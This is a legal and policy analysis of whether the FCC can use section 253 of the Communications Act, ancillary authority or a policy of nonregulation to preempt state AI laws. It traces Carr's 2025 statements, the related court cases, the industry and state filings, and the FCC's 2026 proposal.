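# Can the FCC override state AI laws? Brendan Carr's claim and its critics

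## Carr's claim and the law behind it

Brendan Carr chairs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates telephone service, broadcasting and cable in the United States. In July 2025 he said it was possible that the FCC could override state laws on artificial intelligence. When federal law displaces state or local law, this is called preemption. Carr pointed to the Communications Act as a possible source of that power. The Act, passed in 1934 and heavily amended in 1996, created the FCC and sets out what it may do. Congress did not write it with AI in mind, so Carr's claim depends on whether a power granted for other purposes also lets the FCC preempt state AI laws.

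An agency's existing powers matter because Congress has passed no statute overriding state AI laws. In 2025, lawmakers dropped a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws from a budget bill, as Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* recounts. Governors, state legislators and attorneys general of both parties had opposed the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025). By then, states had passed dozens of AI laws in three years, on subjects including election deepfakes and biased lending software. New federal proposals followed in 2026, including a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would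 let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had their own draft that would override state AI laws. In December, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still described American AI law as a patchwork and a federal standard as a possibility.

In Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, Harold Feld, the open-internet nonprofit's senior vice president, says the focus is on the FCC because no other federal agency has both a power to preempt and a jurisdiction that is "even vaguely relevant". If Carr is right, a majority of FCC commissioners could vote to preempt state AI laws, which Congress declined to do by statute.

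### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025), a study of the FCC's preemption powers by the research arm of Congress, lists three ways this happens. In express preemption, Congress states in a statute which state laws give way. The part of the Communications Act on cable television, for example, preempts state laws inconsistent with it. In field preemption, federal regulation covers a subject so completely that it leaves no room for state law. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

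Field preemption is a poor fit for state AI laws. The Communications Act expressly keeps a role for the states, and in 2024 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit refused to find that the Act occupies even the field of rates for interstate communications services. If Congress didn't take over that whole field, it can hardly have taken over AI. The Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce doesn't preempt these laws by itself either. As Public Knowledge points out, the grant lets Congress legislate, but until it does, a state law can survive even if it affects business in other states. The Supreme Court, for example, let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined animals, including animals raised in other states. Preemption would therefore have to rest on an express clause that happens to cover AI laws or on a conflict with a federal rule, which the FCC could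 write only if it has the authority.

Agency rules can preempt state law with the same force as statutes, and Congress doesn't always have to authorize preemption expressly. But in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an agency may preempt only "within the scope of its congressionally delegated authority". The Congressional Research Service asks two questions about any FCC preemption: does the FCC have jurisdiction over the thing it wants to free from state law, and does any provision of the Act limit or define preemption there? A president can't expand the authority Congress delegated, so the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and Executive Order 14365 of that December could tell the FCC to look at its existing powers but couldn't add to them.

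In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that Congress can give an agency the power to preempt state law even in an area the agency can't regulate. The majority insisted that Congress must do this expressly, while a dissenting judge thought an implied grant could be enough. Section 253 of the Communications Act, which Carr cites, is an express grant. It therefore offers a way around the jurisdiction question, which explains much of why he chose it. The section covers state and local rules that prohibit, or in effect prohibit, anyone from providing a "telecommunications service", so its reach depends heavily on what that term means.

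### Telecommunications, information and the *Ohio Telecom* decision

A telecommunications service, such as ordinary telephone service, is sold to the public and carries the user's words or data from one place to another without changing them. The Act treats a company that sells it as a common carrier, which must charge just and reasonable rates, avoid unreasonable discrimination between customers and let other carriers connect to its network. An information service offers people a capability to create, store, process or retrieve information "via telecommunications", and the FCC has little direct power over this class. The two classes are mutually exclusive, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains, so a service's classification largely determines how much power the FCC has over it.

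For years the FCC couldn't decide how to classify broadband. In 2015 it chose telecommunications service so it could impose net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Under Ajit Pai, chair in the first Trump administration, it changed broadband back to an information service and repealed the net neutrality rules. It also tried to bar states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the reclassification but struck down the ban on state rules, because an agency that has disclaimed authority over broadband can't stop states from regulating it.

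Two later cases extended the same reasoning. The Second Circuit let stand a New York law on broadband prices for poorer customers, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit did the same for California's net neutrality law. The California case comes closest to the argument over AI. The challengers said the state law conflicted with a federal policy of leaving broadband alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judges replied that a decision not to regulate can preempt state law only where the agency had the power to regulate and chose not to use it. The same objection applies to the argument that the FCC should preempt state AI laws to keep regulation light.

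In April 2024 the FCC reversed itself again and classified broadband as a telecommunications service. Courts had upheld its earlier reversals under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Two months after the new order, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading themselves.

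The Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's 2024 net neutrality rules on 2 January 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*. The decision was unanimous and Judge Griffin wrote it, according to Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Applying Loper Bright Rejects FCC's Net Neutrality Regulations*. The judges relied on the words "offering of a capability" in the definition of an information service. They reasoned that broadband providers plainly offer a capability because they let users reach and engage with other people's content, such as social media and online shops, so broadband is an information service. They reached the same result for mobile broadband under a parallel pair of definitions. The Supreme Court had upheld the information-service label under *Chevron* in *Brand X* (2005), but the Sixth Circuit did not treat that case as binding because it concerned a different FCC order. The judges also saw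 no need to decide whether net neutrality was a "major question", one so large that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it acts.

Carr, then a commissioner and not yet chair, welcomed the ruling, but it makes his later claim harder to defend. The FCC can no longer count on gaining authority over broadband by reclassifying it, and a court reviewing Carr's reading of section 253 would owe it no deference.

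AI is even further from a telecommunications service than broadband is. A chatbot generates and processes information rather than selling plain transmission, and it reaches most users over broadband. Public Knowledge's Feld calls AI "the quintessential" information service, but also argues that it may fall outside even that class. Since broadband is no longer a telecommunications service, he argues, a program that runs over it doesn't reach the user "via telecommunications." This second argument is open to dispute, because the Sixth Circuit classified broadband itself as an information service, which by definition requires underlying telecommunications, and an AI service arguably travels over the same transmission. But Carr gains little from winning that point, since AI is not a telecommunications service on either view.

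### From the AI Action Plan to the TechExpo

The White House brought the FCC into the matter on 23 July 2025. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) tells the FCC to "evaluate" whether state AI rules "interfere with" the agency's duties and powers under the Communications Act, but it does not order preemption. It also says that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. The Institute for Law & AI read the plan as suggesting that the FCC could preempt some state AI rules under section 253, but thought it uncertain how far such preemption could go.

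Carr first responded in an FCC press release that day, *Carr Applauds President Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025). He praised the president's leadership and looked forward to "supporting these national priorities", but made no claim about the FCC's authority over state AI laws.

Carr made the claim the next day, 24 July, when he spoke to reporters after the FCC's monthly meeting. Asked about preempting state AI laws, he said "it's possible" and pointed to section 253 and to section 332, which concerns mobile services. PYMNTS reported this in *FCC Signals Possible Preemption of State AI Laws, Citing Communications Act Authority* (2025), citing Politico. Carr also said that a team run mainly from the general counsel's office would examine the agency's authority with "an open mind", according to Communications Daily's *FCC Looking at Preemption Authority for Role in White House AI Plan*. He described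 the aim as removing barriers to building AI infrastructure, which is narrower than policing how states regulate AI models.

Anna Gomez, a Democratic commissioner, disagreed at her own news conference the same day, saying that the Communications Act gives the FCC no authority over AI. She added that if the administration wanted AI to spread, it was going about it badly because it had turned against subsidies for high-capacity fiber in BEAD, the federal broadband grant program.

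Gomez is right about jurisdiction, but her objection doesn't entirely rule out using section 253 against state AI laws. Whether the section applies depends on how a state law affects telecommunications service, whatever the law's subject. Carr would have to find a state AI law that actually stops a company from offering telephone service. Such a law could fall within section 253 even though the FCC has no general authority over AI.

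Carr raised the idea at Politico's AI & Tech Summit in Washington on 16 September. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* (2025) reports that he said "We do have some authorities under Section 253" and that the FCC can step in when a state or local law prohibits the deployment of "modern infrastructure". He included the review in a proposal on wired networks that the commissioners were due to consider on 30 September. On AI, he said the agency would "see if there are laws" that hold back investment in infrastructure and ask for public comment.

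At the end of the month, Carr told the SCTE TechExpo, a cable-industry trade show in Washington, that the FCC was exploring whether it could preempt "heavy handed" state AI rules. This time Carr described the statute in terms closer to its text, saying that the Act lets the FCC preempt rules that "effectively prohibit the provision of telecom services". But the next sentence that Route Fifty quotes is about "a portion of AI services" that states may regulate too heavily. Carr offered no argument that the power to preempt rules on telecom services extends to rules on AI services.

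Carr's claims in these appearances were fairly modest. The FCC has an undisputed power under section 253 to preempt state rules that keep companies from providing telecommunications service. "Modern infrastructure" is a stretch, since the phrase isn't in the section's operative text and could include data centers, which don't sell transmission to the public. Carr always left open whether any state AI law falls under this power, saying "possible" in July and "may" repeatedly at the TechExpo. None of these outlets quotes Carr naming a state AI law that stops anyone from providing telecommunications service. Olivia Trusty, another commissioner, was just as guarded at the TechExpo. She said she was "open to looking at other ways" to see whether state AI rules interfere with the FCC's work, which is nearly the wording of the Action Plan.

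### What the experts doubted

Route Fifty contrasted Carr's remarks with the views of "experts inside and outside of Congress". The experts inside Congress are the lawyers Chris Linebaugh and Eric Holmes. In the May 2025 edition of *Stepping In*, they wrote that the FCC's power to preempt is "not boundless" and that it generally reaches state laws on a communications service only if the FCC has jurisdiction over that service. They were writing about broadband, cable and telephone networks two months before the Action Plan, so they were not assessing Carr's claim. But the rule they describe is general, and Carr's critics only had to apply it to what he said.

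Feld, the outside expert, did apply it and concluded that on the precedents this "isn't even a close call". His organization is an advocate in these fights, so his argument needs checking, but its main point holds up well. The premise that broadband is an information service comes from the court ruling that Carr welcomed, and the rule that an agency can't preempt where it can't regulate comes from a line of appeals court decisions. Feld also checked whether the FCC might have ancillary authority, an implied power over matters close to its assigned duties, and found none that would reach AI.

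The lawyers and scholars whom Bloomberg Government interviewed in July had similar doubts for different reasons. Scott Kohler of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that courts hesitate to displace state law without a specific declaration of intent and a conflict that is "genuine, not merely hypothetical". Kohler also saw a problem of definition, because many of the laws at issue deal with elections, privacy or consumer protection, which states have long regulated and which involve AI only incidentally. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that because the FCC has no authority over social media, it is hard to see what authority it has over AI. Carr nearly conceded the premise at the Politico event, where he said that the agency's authority "declines when you get to social media".

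Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, was the most willing to look for something the FCC could do. She suggested that it might explore preempting state rules on labels for AI-generated election ads, since it regulates broadcasting, or oppose state limits on where companies may put AI-related telecommunications equipment. Both ideas involve areas the FCC already oversees, and neither would affect state laws on how developers build or test AI models. Goodman guessed that "there probably isn't much there", though she expected the agency to start asking.

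Feld also hedged, but for different reasons. He acknowledged that nothing was certain before a Supreme Court that, in his view, was bending over backward for the Trump administration, and that someone cleverer might still propose a theory in response to the inquiry the FCC was about to open.

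## Does section 253 reach state AI laws?

Congress added section 253 to the Communications Act in 1996 to open local telephone markets to competition. The section doesn't mention AI, so Carr's claim depends on how a particular AI law affects telecommunications service.

### The ban and its exceptions

Under subsection (a), no state or local legal requirement may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any entity's ability to provide a telecommunications service. A challenger has to show that a state or local requirement bans, explicitly or in practice, the provision of a telecommunications service that somebody provides or wants to provide.

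Subsection (b) allows some state requirements that would otherwise violate subsection (a). They must be competitively neutral, meaning they don't favor one company over its rivals, and necessary for one of a few purposes, including public safety and consumer rights. Many state AI laws have those purposes. But a state needs (b) only if its law violates (a), and it would then have to defend the law as necessary, not merely useful.

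Subsection (c) preserves local control of public rights-of-way, the streets and roadsides where companies lay cable. Governments may manage them and charge "fair and reasonable compensation" for their use, provided they publish the charges and treat competitors alike. The subsection affects construction permits but has little bearing on laws about AI models.

Subsection (d) requires the FCC, after notice and public comment, to preempt a specific requirement that violates (a) or (b), but only as far as necessary to correct the violation. The FCC's *Build America* (2025), the notice that opened its inquiry into wired networks, lists earlier uses of this power against exclusive franchises, rules that shielded rural telephone companies from competition, construction obligations on new entrants and duplicate charges for rights-of-way. All of these rules applied to telecommunications companies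 as such.

The FCC also says it can declare a whole category of state or local laws inconsistent with section 253(a), as it did in 2018 with moratoria on network construction. That precedent is hard to apply to state AI laws. A single ruling can cover moratoria because they all stop construction. State AI laws share a subject, but a ban on election deepfakes and a rule on automated lending have no common effect on telephone service.

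### What counts as an effective prohibition

Few states forbid telephone service outright, so most disputes are about laws that may have the effect of prohibiting it. Under a test the FCC adopted in 1997, a requirement is an effective prohibition if it "materially inhibits" a company's ability to compete in a fair and balanced legal and regulatory environment.

In September 2018 the FCC applied this test to small cells, the compact antennas that carriers attach to utility poles and streetlights. A 5G network needs many of them, and the FCC reasoned that local fees that look small for one antenna could stop a deployment when multiplied across a city. It limited these fees to local governments' costs and gave those governments 60 days to decide on an antenna for an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new structure. It based the deadlines on section 332, which covers mobile services.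 In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020) the Ninth Circuit upheld the fee limits, the deadlines and the ruling on moratoria, but struck down two of the three conditions that the FCC had put on local rules about the antennas' appearance.

Carr has some support in the 2018 order, where the FCC wrote that a law can fail the test by materially inhibiting a carrier from "introducing new services or otherwise improving service capabilities", even if the carrier already offers service in the area. A carrier could argue that a state law does this if it keeps the carrier from using AI to make its network faster or more reliable.

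A court would follow this reasoning only so far. In a 2008 case between Sprint and San Diego County, the Ninth Circuit held that a rule must actually or effectively prohibit service, and that the mere possibility of a prohibition is not enough. *City of Portland* also relied partly on *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court has since abolished. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association of competitive network companies, concedes this but argues that the statute's plain meaning leads to the same result. That is plausible for fees and delays that stall construction, but much harder to argue for a law that nobody has yet shown to affect any network.

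### The questions of 30 September 2025

The FCC raised AI in two documents that it adopted on the same day. The wireline document (FCC 25-66, docket 25-253) is a notice of inquiry, which asks for public comment but proposes no rule. Its one question about AI is whether the FCC should consider if laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" prohibit wireline telecommunications service or have that effect. The FCC asked anyone who identified such a law to explain how it prohibits service and why neither section 253(b) nor section 253(c) protects it. In her statement on the vote, Gomez called the agency's authority in this area "dubious at best" and warned against "getting sidetracked". Carr and Trusty didn't mention AI in their statements.

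The wireless document (FCC 25-67, docket 25-276) is a notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency normally has to issue before it adopts binding rules. In four paragraphs on AI, the FCC noted that mobile operators use AI to manage their networks and face a growing variety of state and local rules on it. It asked whether those rules may effectively prohibit carriers from providing service "using AI technologies". The last three words stretch the statute, which protects the ability to provide a service, not the choice of tools. The FCC could cite its 1997 decision that section 253 barred Texas from restricting the "means or facilities" through which a company could provide service. But that case involved construction obligations heavy enough to keep some companies out of the market.

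The FCC also asked commenters to "provide legal theories" on how it has authority to preempt state and local AI regulations. According to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Releases Adopted NPRM Proposing Reforms to Streamline Tower and Wireless Infrastructure* (2025), the FCC added this request between the draft and adoption. The request shows that the FCC had not settled on a theory, but it is not an admission that the FCC lacks authority, since agencies often seek comment on their own authority. The rule text attached to the notice concerns changes to existing wireless sites, such as towers disguised as trees, and does not mention AI.

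The FCC also cited section 332(c)(7) for wireless networks. This provision limits how state and local governments regulate the "placement, construction, and modification" of wireless facilities, and it contains the same ban on effective prohibitions as section 253. A law about how companies build or use AI models doesn't regulate where antennas go, so the provision adds little to Carr's case.

### The industry's theory

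INCOMPAS offered a theory of how section 253 could reach state AI laws in its November 2025 comments on the wireline inquiry. Its best argument is that carriers use algorithms to direct traffic, detect fraud and block robocalls, and a broad state AI law could restrict those tools. On this theory, the FCC would be protecting telephone service, which section 253 plainly covers, and AI would matter only as equipment used to provide that service. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also pointed to network management and self-repairing networks.

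INCOMPAS also based its argument on shared, or "commingled", facilities. The same fiber carries telephone calls and AI traffic, so a government that blocks the fiber blocks both. The FCC has held since 2007 that wireless equipment doesn't lose its protection because it also carries an information service, and it applied the same principle to section 253 in 2018. This is a good argument against a rule that stops a company from laying fiber, but it doesn't extend the protection to every service that runs over the fiber.

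INCOMPAS's broadest argument is that conflicting state laws would reduce investment in fiber. Companies decide where to lay fiber by estimating future traffic, and the association argued that such laws make it hard to know where AI applications "will be viable". If that effect on investment were enough, section 253 would reach any state law that reduces internet traffic, including limits on online gambling or on children's use of social media. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's requirement of an actual or effective prohibition.

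The FCC reported in a note to the wireless document that CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, had urged it to consider whether state and local broadband laws could impede AI development. That has the statute backward, because section 253 protects telecommunications service from state law. Harm to AI development counts only if it also keeps someone from providing that service.

INCOMPAS wrote that the state bills "have the potential to create" barriers and asked the FCC to solicit specific examples. The theory is coherent, but a preemption order under section 253(d) would require an enacted law with an actual effect.

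### What the critics answered

Feld of Public Knowledge had already answered part of this theory. He argued that even if AI counted as infrastructure, it would not be a telecommunications service, and section 253 protects only telecommunications services. He took the FCC's interest in commingled facilities as an implicit acknowledgment that the agency must find a telecommunications service before it can act.

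Feld's reading refutes the idea that section 253 protects AI companies. It doesn't fully answer INCOMPAS, whose carriers sell telephone service and use AI to run it. Feld wrote before the inquiry opened and had only Carr's remarks and a draft to work from.

Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia replied to the industry comments in a joint filing, *Reply Comments of the States* (2025). It is dated 17 December, the FCC's deadline for replies, although Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* gives 18 December and Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* gives 19 December. The signatories included the Republican attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah, so opposition to preemption was not confined to Democrats.

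The attorneys general argued, as Feld did, that the FCC can't preempt where it can't regulate. They added that Congress must be "unmistakably clear" before an agency upsets the usual balance between federal and state power. Section 253 is fairly clear about state laws that prohibit telecommunications service, so this argument is strongest against a ruling on AI laws in general. Their more damaging point was that AI applications use telecommunications, and the FCC had not even tried to show that state oversight of AI keeps anyone from providing it.

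The attorneys general also called the inquiry too vague to support any action. Neither the FCC nor the industry commenters had defined AI, and the FCC had not identified a single state law that it might preempt. A notice of inquiry binds nobody, so its vagueness is not yet a legal defect, but it would become one if the FCC went straight from the inquiry to a declaratory ruling against a category of laws. The attorneys general were trying to prevent such a ruling.

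The last part of the filing lists the laws states could lose, which cover deepfakes, telling consumers when they are dealing with AI, software that sets rents, scams, the use of people's identities in AI-generated content, and opting out of automated decisions. The attorneys general wrote that none of these is "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, and they are right. They were less convincing when they warned that the FCC could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations. Section 253 wouldn't let the FCC do that unless the discipline kept somebody from providing telecommunications service, and the FCC hadn't suggested that it did.

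The state attorneys general submitted a second filing, *Reply Comments of the States* (2026), in the wireless docket on 15 January 2026, with 19 signatories. According to Regulatory Oversight, 18 of them, including Tennessee, had joined the first filing and Michigan was new, while Arizona, the District of Columbia, New Mexico, Rhode Island and Utah did not sign again. The attorneys general largely repeated their earlier arguments, but added that treating AI rules as rules about siting wireless equipment would be "blatantly unlawful" and mocked the request for legal theories as an attempt to "crowdsource legal authority". The vagueness objection is also stronger here, since a notice of proposed rulemaking can lead to a binding rule, and the public can't comment usefully on a rule that nobody has described.

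### The June 2026 proposal

On 25 June 2026 the FCC moved the wireline docket from questions to proposed rules. The FCC's *Build America* (2026) (FCC 26-40) contains four main proposals:

- The FCC would presume a violation of section 253 when a state or local government takes more than 120 days to act on a request to use rights-of-way.
- Fees would have to approximate the government's actual costs.
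- Free conduit, fiber or other benefits that a government demands would count toward the limits on fees.
- A government could not impose slower procedures or higher fees because a line will also carry other services.

The AI question did not become a proposal. The FCC left it out of its account of what it had asked in 2025, and its August abstract in the Federal Register doesn't mention AI (FCC, 2026). Gomez, who had objected to the question in September 2025, voted for the proposal. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, Gomez (2026) mentioned AI only as a reason to build wired networks quickly.

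Part of the reasoning behind the industry's theory did survive. In the passage on commingled facilities, the FCC gave state regulation of broadband rates as an example of a requirement that frustrates telecommunications service. A cable group had argued that broadband pays for the network, so a state that makes broadband unprofitable may also lose the telephone service that would have run over the same lines. INCOMPAS's argument about AI demand has the same structure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the adopted text, notes that the FCC added the example late. But the presumption the FCC proposed covers only processing times and fees, so even if adopted it would not preempt a state AI law.

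The FCC also wrote in a note that it was evaluating complaints about "certain specific state and local government requirements" to decide whether to start preemption proceedings on its own initiative. It did not identify the requirements. Comments on the proposal closed on 21 September and replies on 5 November. The proposal belongs to the wireline docket, so it did not resolve the AI questions in the wireless one.

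### Three cases

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It is a state statute, so it meets the first element of (a), but it fails the other two. The developers it regulates are not providing a telecommunications service when they offer a model, and a carrier can keep selling telephone service whether or not they comply. The Center for Regulatory Freedom at the CPAC Foundation, a conservative group, suggested in the wireless docket that required AI studies, audits and disclosures can act as indirect moratoria. A carrier might conceivably make that argument about duties that delay its own network, but SB 53 puts its duties on model developers. Because the law falls outside (a), California would not need the exceptions in (b).

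Suppose a state forbids telephone carriers to let AI reroute calls unless an employee approves each change. This law regulates how a carrier provides a telecommunications service, so it meets the first two elements. Whether it meets the third depends on evidence of its effects. If software must react to congestion within seconds, waiting for approval could cause calls to fail across the network, and the carrier would have a good claim of effective prohibition. A duty to audit the same software once a year would probably fall far short of that. The state could still invoke (b), perhaps by showing that automated rerouting had cut off emergency calls, but it would have to prove that the restriction was necessary and applied evenly to competing carriers. If the restriction were one clause of a general AI statute, (d) would let the FCC preempt that clause as applied to telephone networks and leave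 the rest in force.

The third case is a county's year-long delay in permitting a fiber hut, a small building that houses the equipment for a fiber line. A local permit requirement meets the first element. The second is met if the line carries telephone service along with AI traffic. If the line carries only broadband, the second element is disputed. Local governments read *Mozilla* as excluding broadband-only networks, while the FCC's position is that section 253 protects any infrastructure that enables a company to provide telecommunications service. A year's delay could well be an effective prohibition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the FCC extended its proposed 120-day limit to fiber huts outside the right-of-way. On private land, the county couldn't rely on its power over rights-of-way under (c), though it might have a safety reason under (b).

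The carrier could win this case, but the dispute would be over a building permit, and the result would be the same if no AI traffic used the line. INCOMPAS describes a variant in which the county issues the permit only to companies with an AI governance certificate. Section 253 could then bar the county from requiring the certificate to build the hut, but this would not affect the state's power to require one from companies that develop or sell AI.

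## Does the FCC have any other power over AI?

Section 253 applies to a state AI law only if the law stops someone from providing telecommunications service. To preempt more widely, the FCC needs either some other power over AI or a legal theory that lets it preempt without one. Even some opponents of state AI laws doubt that it has either. Lawrence Spiwak heads the Phoenix Center, a telecommunications policy institute. In *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?*, he argues for a single national framework and complains that states enacted nearly 145 AI laws in 2025, but he thinks it "highly unlikely" that the FCC will succeed.

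He also warns that stretching the Communications Act to cover AI could greatly expand the FCC's powers. Under the rule in *Louisiana*, an agency can't preempt where it can't regulate. To displace a California AI law under the Act, the FCC would therefore have to claim the power to regulate AI, and a later commission could use that power to write strict rules.

### Ancillary authority

The Act gives the FCC express power over telephone carriers, radio and television stations, and cable. Ancillary authority lets it go somewhat further. The Supreme Court recognized this authority in *United States v. Southwestern Cable* (1968), before Congress had legislated on cable television. The Court let the FCC regulate cable only as far as this helped it carry out its broadcasting duties.

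The subject of the rule must fall within the FCC's general jurisdiction, which covers interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio. The rule must also be "reasonably ancillary" to the effective performance of a duty that Congress assigned to the agency, so serving a good purpose is not enough.

The FCC failed the first condition in the D.C. Circuit's *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005). Broadcasters and studios feared that viewers would copy digital television programs onto the internet, so in 2003 the FCC required new receivers to recognize the "broadcast flag", a code in the signal that kept the receiver from redistributing the program. The flag took effect only after the transmission was complete. The judges held that the FCC has jurisdiction over receivers only while they are receiving, so the rules were "ancillary to nothing". They cited with approval a 1972 decision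 that the FCC couldn't halt construction of the Sears Tower in Chicago. A citizens' group had said the building would put ghost images on television screens across the area, but an activity that disturbs communication by wire or radio isn't necessarily such communication itself.

Feld of Public Knowledge reads the broadcast flag case as excluding from the FCC's authority whatever happens before or after a transmission. The decision dealt only with what happens after, but its reasoning seems to cover both. A developer trains and tests a model before any user connects to it, and a chatbot composes its answer on a server after the question has arrived. An FCC lawyer could reply that a chatbot, unlike a television receiver that has finished receiving, can't serve anyone without sending messages back and forth. That distinction is fair for rules about live conversations, but not for rules about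 training and testing. It would also satisfy only the first condition, and the FCC would still have to name the duty its AI rule helped it perform.

The FCC would also have trouble using its general powers to regulate content. In 1996 Congress told it to write rules on closed captions but only to report on video description, in which a narrator describes the action for blind viewers. In 2000 the FCC voted 3–2 to require larger broadcasters and popular cable channels to provide fifty hours of video description a quarter. It relied on section 1 of the Act, which refers to making communication service available to all Americans. The D.C. Circuit struck the rules down in *Motion Picture Association of America, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002). It held that section 1 concerns access to transmissions, while video description requires new content in the form of a second script.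 It also held that the Act's general rulemaking clauses didn't authorize the rules. The FCC reinstated the rules, with changes, only after Congress passed a new statute in 2010 (Browne, 2011, *FCC Adopts Video Description Regulations*).

An FCC rule on what AI systems may generate would face the same objection, and the FCC's case would be weaker because it regulates television but not AI systems. State deepfake laws are largely about content, so the FCC would struggle to show that it could regulate the subject itself.

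Ancillary authority could still matter in narrow cases. If the FCC required telephone carriers to block fraudulent calls automatically, and a state forbade them to block calls without human review, the FCC would have a good case for preempting the state rule. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Act generally keeps the agency out of purely intrastate service, but that courts make an exception when the intrastate part can't be separated from the interstate part and the state rule would defeat a valid federal one. Preemption of this kind would protect a carrier's call-handling software, but not a company that sells a chatbot.

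### The argument from nonregulation

Another argument is that state AI laws can conflict with federal law even if there is no FCC or other federal rule about AI. Federal policy has long been to leave information services alone, and a state that regulates one interferes with that policy. On this view, the same reasoning applies to state AI laws if AI is an information service.

The strongest support comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Charter Advanced Services (MN), LLC v. Lange* (2018), a case about telephone calls that travel as internet data (voice over internet protocol, or VoIP). The cable company Charter moved its VoIP customers in Minnesota to a new affiliate to reduce state regulation. Minnesota's utilities commission ruled against Charter, and Charter sued.

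The FCC had declined for more than a decade to say whether VoIP was a telecommunications service or an information service, so the judges decided for themselves. A box in the customer's home turned the voice signal into data packets. When the customer called a traditional telephone, Charter's equipment converted the packets into the older format. Two of the three judges held that this conversion "transforms" information, which made the service an information service. Preemption followed almost automatically, as the majority repeated the court's 2007 statement that any state regulation of an information service "conflicts with the federal policy of nonregulation". Judge Grasz dissented on the classification, objecting that Charter's position would let a telephone company escape most of its regulation by moving a converter box inside the customer's house.

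The 2007 case had a stronger legal basis. Minnesota had tried to impose traditional telephone regulation on Vonage, another VoIP company, and the FCC had issued an order preempting the state. The Eighth Circuit upheld that order, as Savage, Halm and Sloan (2007) explain in *U.S. Court of Appeals Affirms FCC Order*. The court relied on the difficulty of separating interstate from intrastate calls. In *Lange*, the FCC had issued no such order for Charter's service, and the majority applied the policy of nonregulation on its own.

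In *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FCC's ban on state broadband rules. Judge Stephen Williams dissented from that ruling, writing that under his colleagues' view the FCC could lawfully free the internet from common-carrier rules but couldn't "give its decision any effect in the real world" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy). Three other appeals courts have since refused to let the FCC's preference for light regulation displace state broadband laws.

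Williams had a practical point, because a national policy of light regulation achieves little if the strictest state sets the terms. But he based the FCC's authority on *Chevron*, an argument the agency had never made, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Administrative Law Recent Case*. The majority answered that discretion to choose between two definitions does not let the agency rework the whole statute around the policy behind its choice. The Supreme Court has since overruled *Chevron*, so the dissent has lost its main legal support.

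Broadband companies tried again in the Ninth Circuit's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), this time against California's net neutrality law. They relied on a 1978 Supreme Court case holding that Washington State couldn't ban large oil tankers from Puget Sound because the Secretary of Transportation had the power to ban them and had chosen not to. The Ninth Circuit found the broadband dispute closer to *Louisiana*, where Congress had denied the FCC power over the intrastate telephone accounting it wanted to control. The FCC had concluded in 2018 that, after reclassification, no statute let it impose net neutrality rules, so it couldn't claim that it had this power and was choosing not to use it.

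The companies also argued that a federal rule requiring broadband providers to disclose how they handle traffic prevented states from imposing anything stricter. The judges rejected that too. They accepted that the FCC can sometimes preempt state regulation of information services, as it had in a 1994 case about the regional telephone companies. In that case, however, the FCC had adopted its own requirements for the companies, and stricter state rules would have defeated those requirements.

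In *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld, by two votes to one, a law that makes providers offer broadband to low-income households for $15 a month, or $20 for a faster connection. The court acknowledged that Congress may create a zone where neither the federal government nor the states regulate, but quoted the Supreme Court's warning that it can't do so "subtly". It also found that states had regulated cable prices when cable had the same light federal status that broadband has now. In 1970 the Supreme Court had affirmed a decision letting Nevada do so. This history weakens the claim that light federal regulation has always implied light state regulation.

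### Could *Lange* carry over to AI?

Read literally, *Lange* fits AI better than it fit Charter, because a chatbot transforms information much more clearly than a telephone adapter does. A developer could also invoke the decision without the FCC's help by suing a state within the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states. District judges there must follow *Lange* where it applies.

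A rule against "any" state regulation of information services would also cover email and web hosting, so it would threaten many privacy and consumer protection laws. A court that wanted to avoid this result could easily confine *Lange* to telephone calls. Charter's service connected to the public telephone network, which the FCC plainly oversees, and the agency had already used its ancillary authority to impose some requirements on services of that kind. Chatbots have no comparable link to the FCC's duties.

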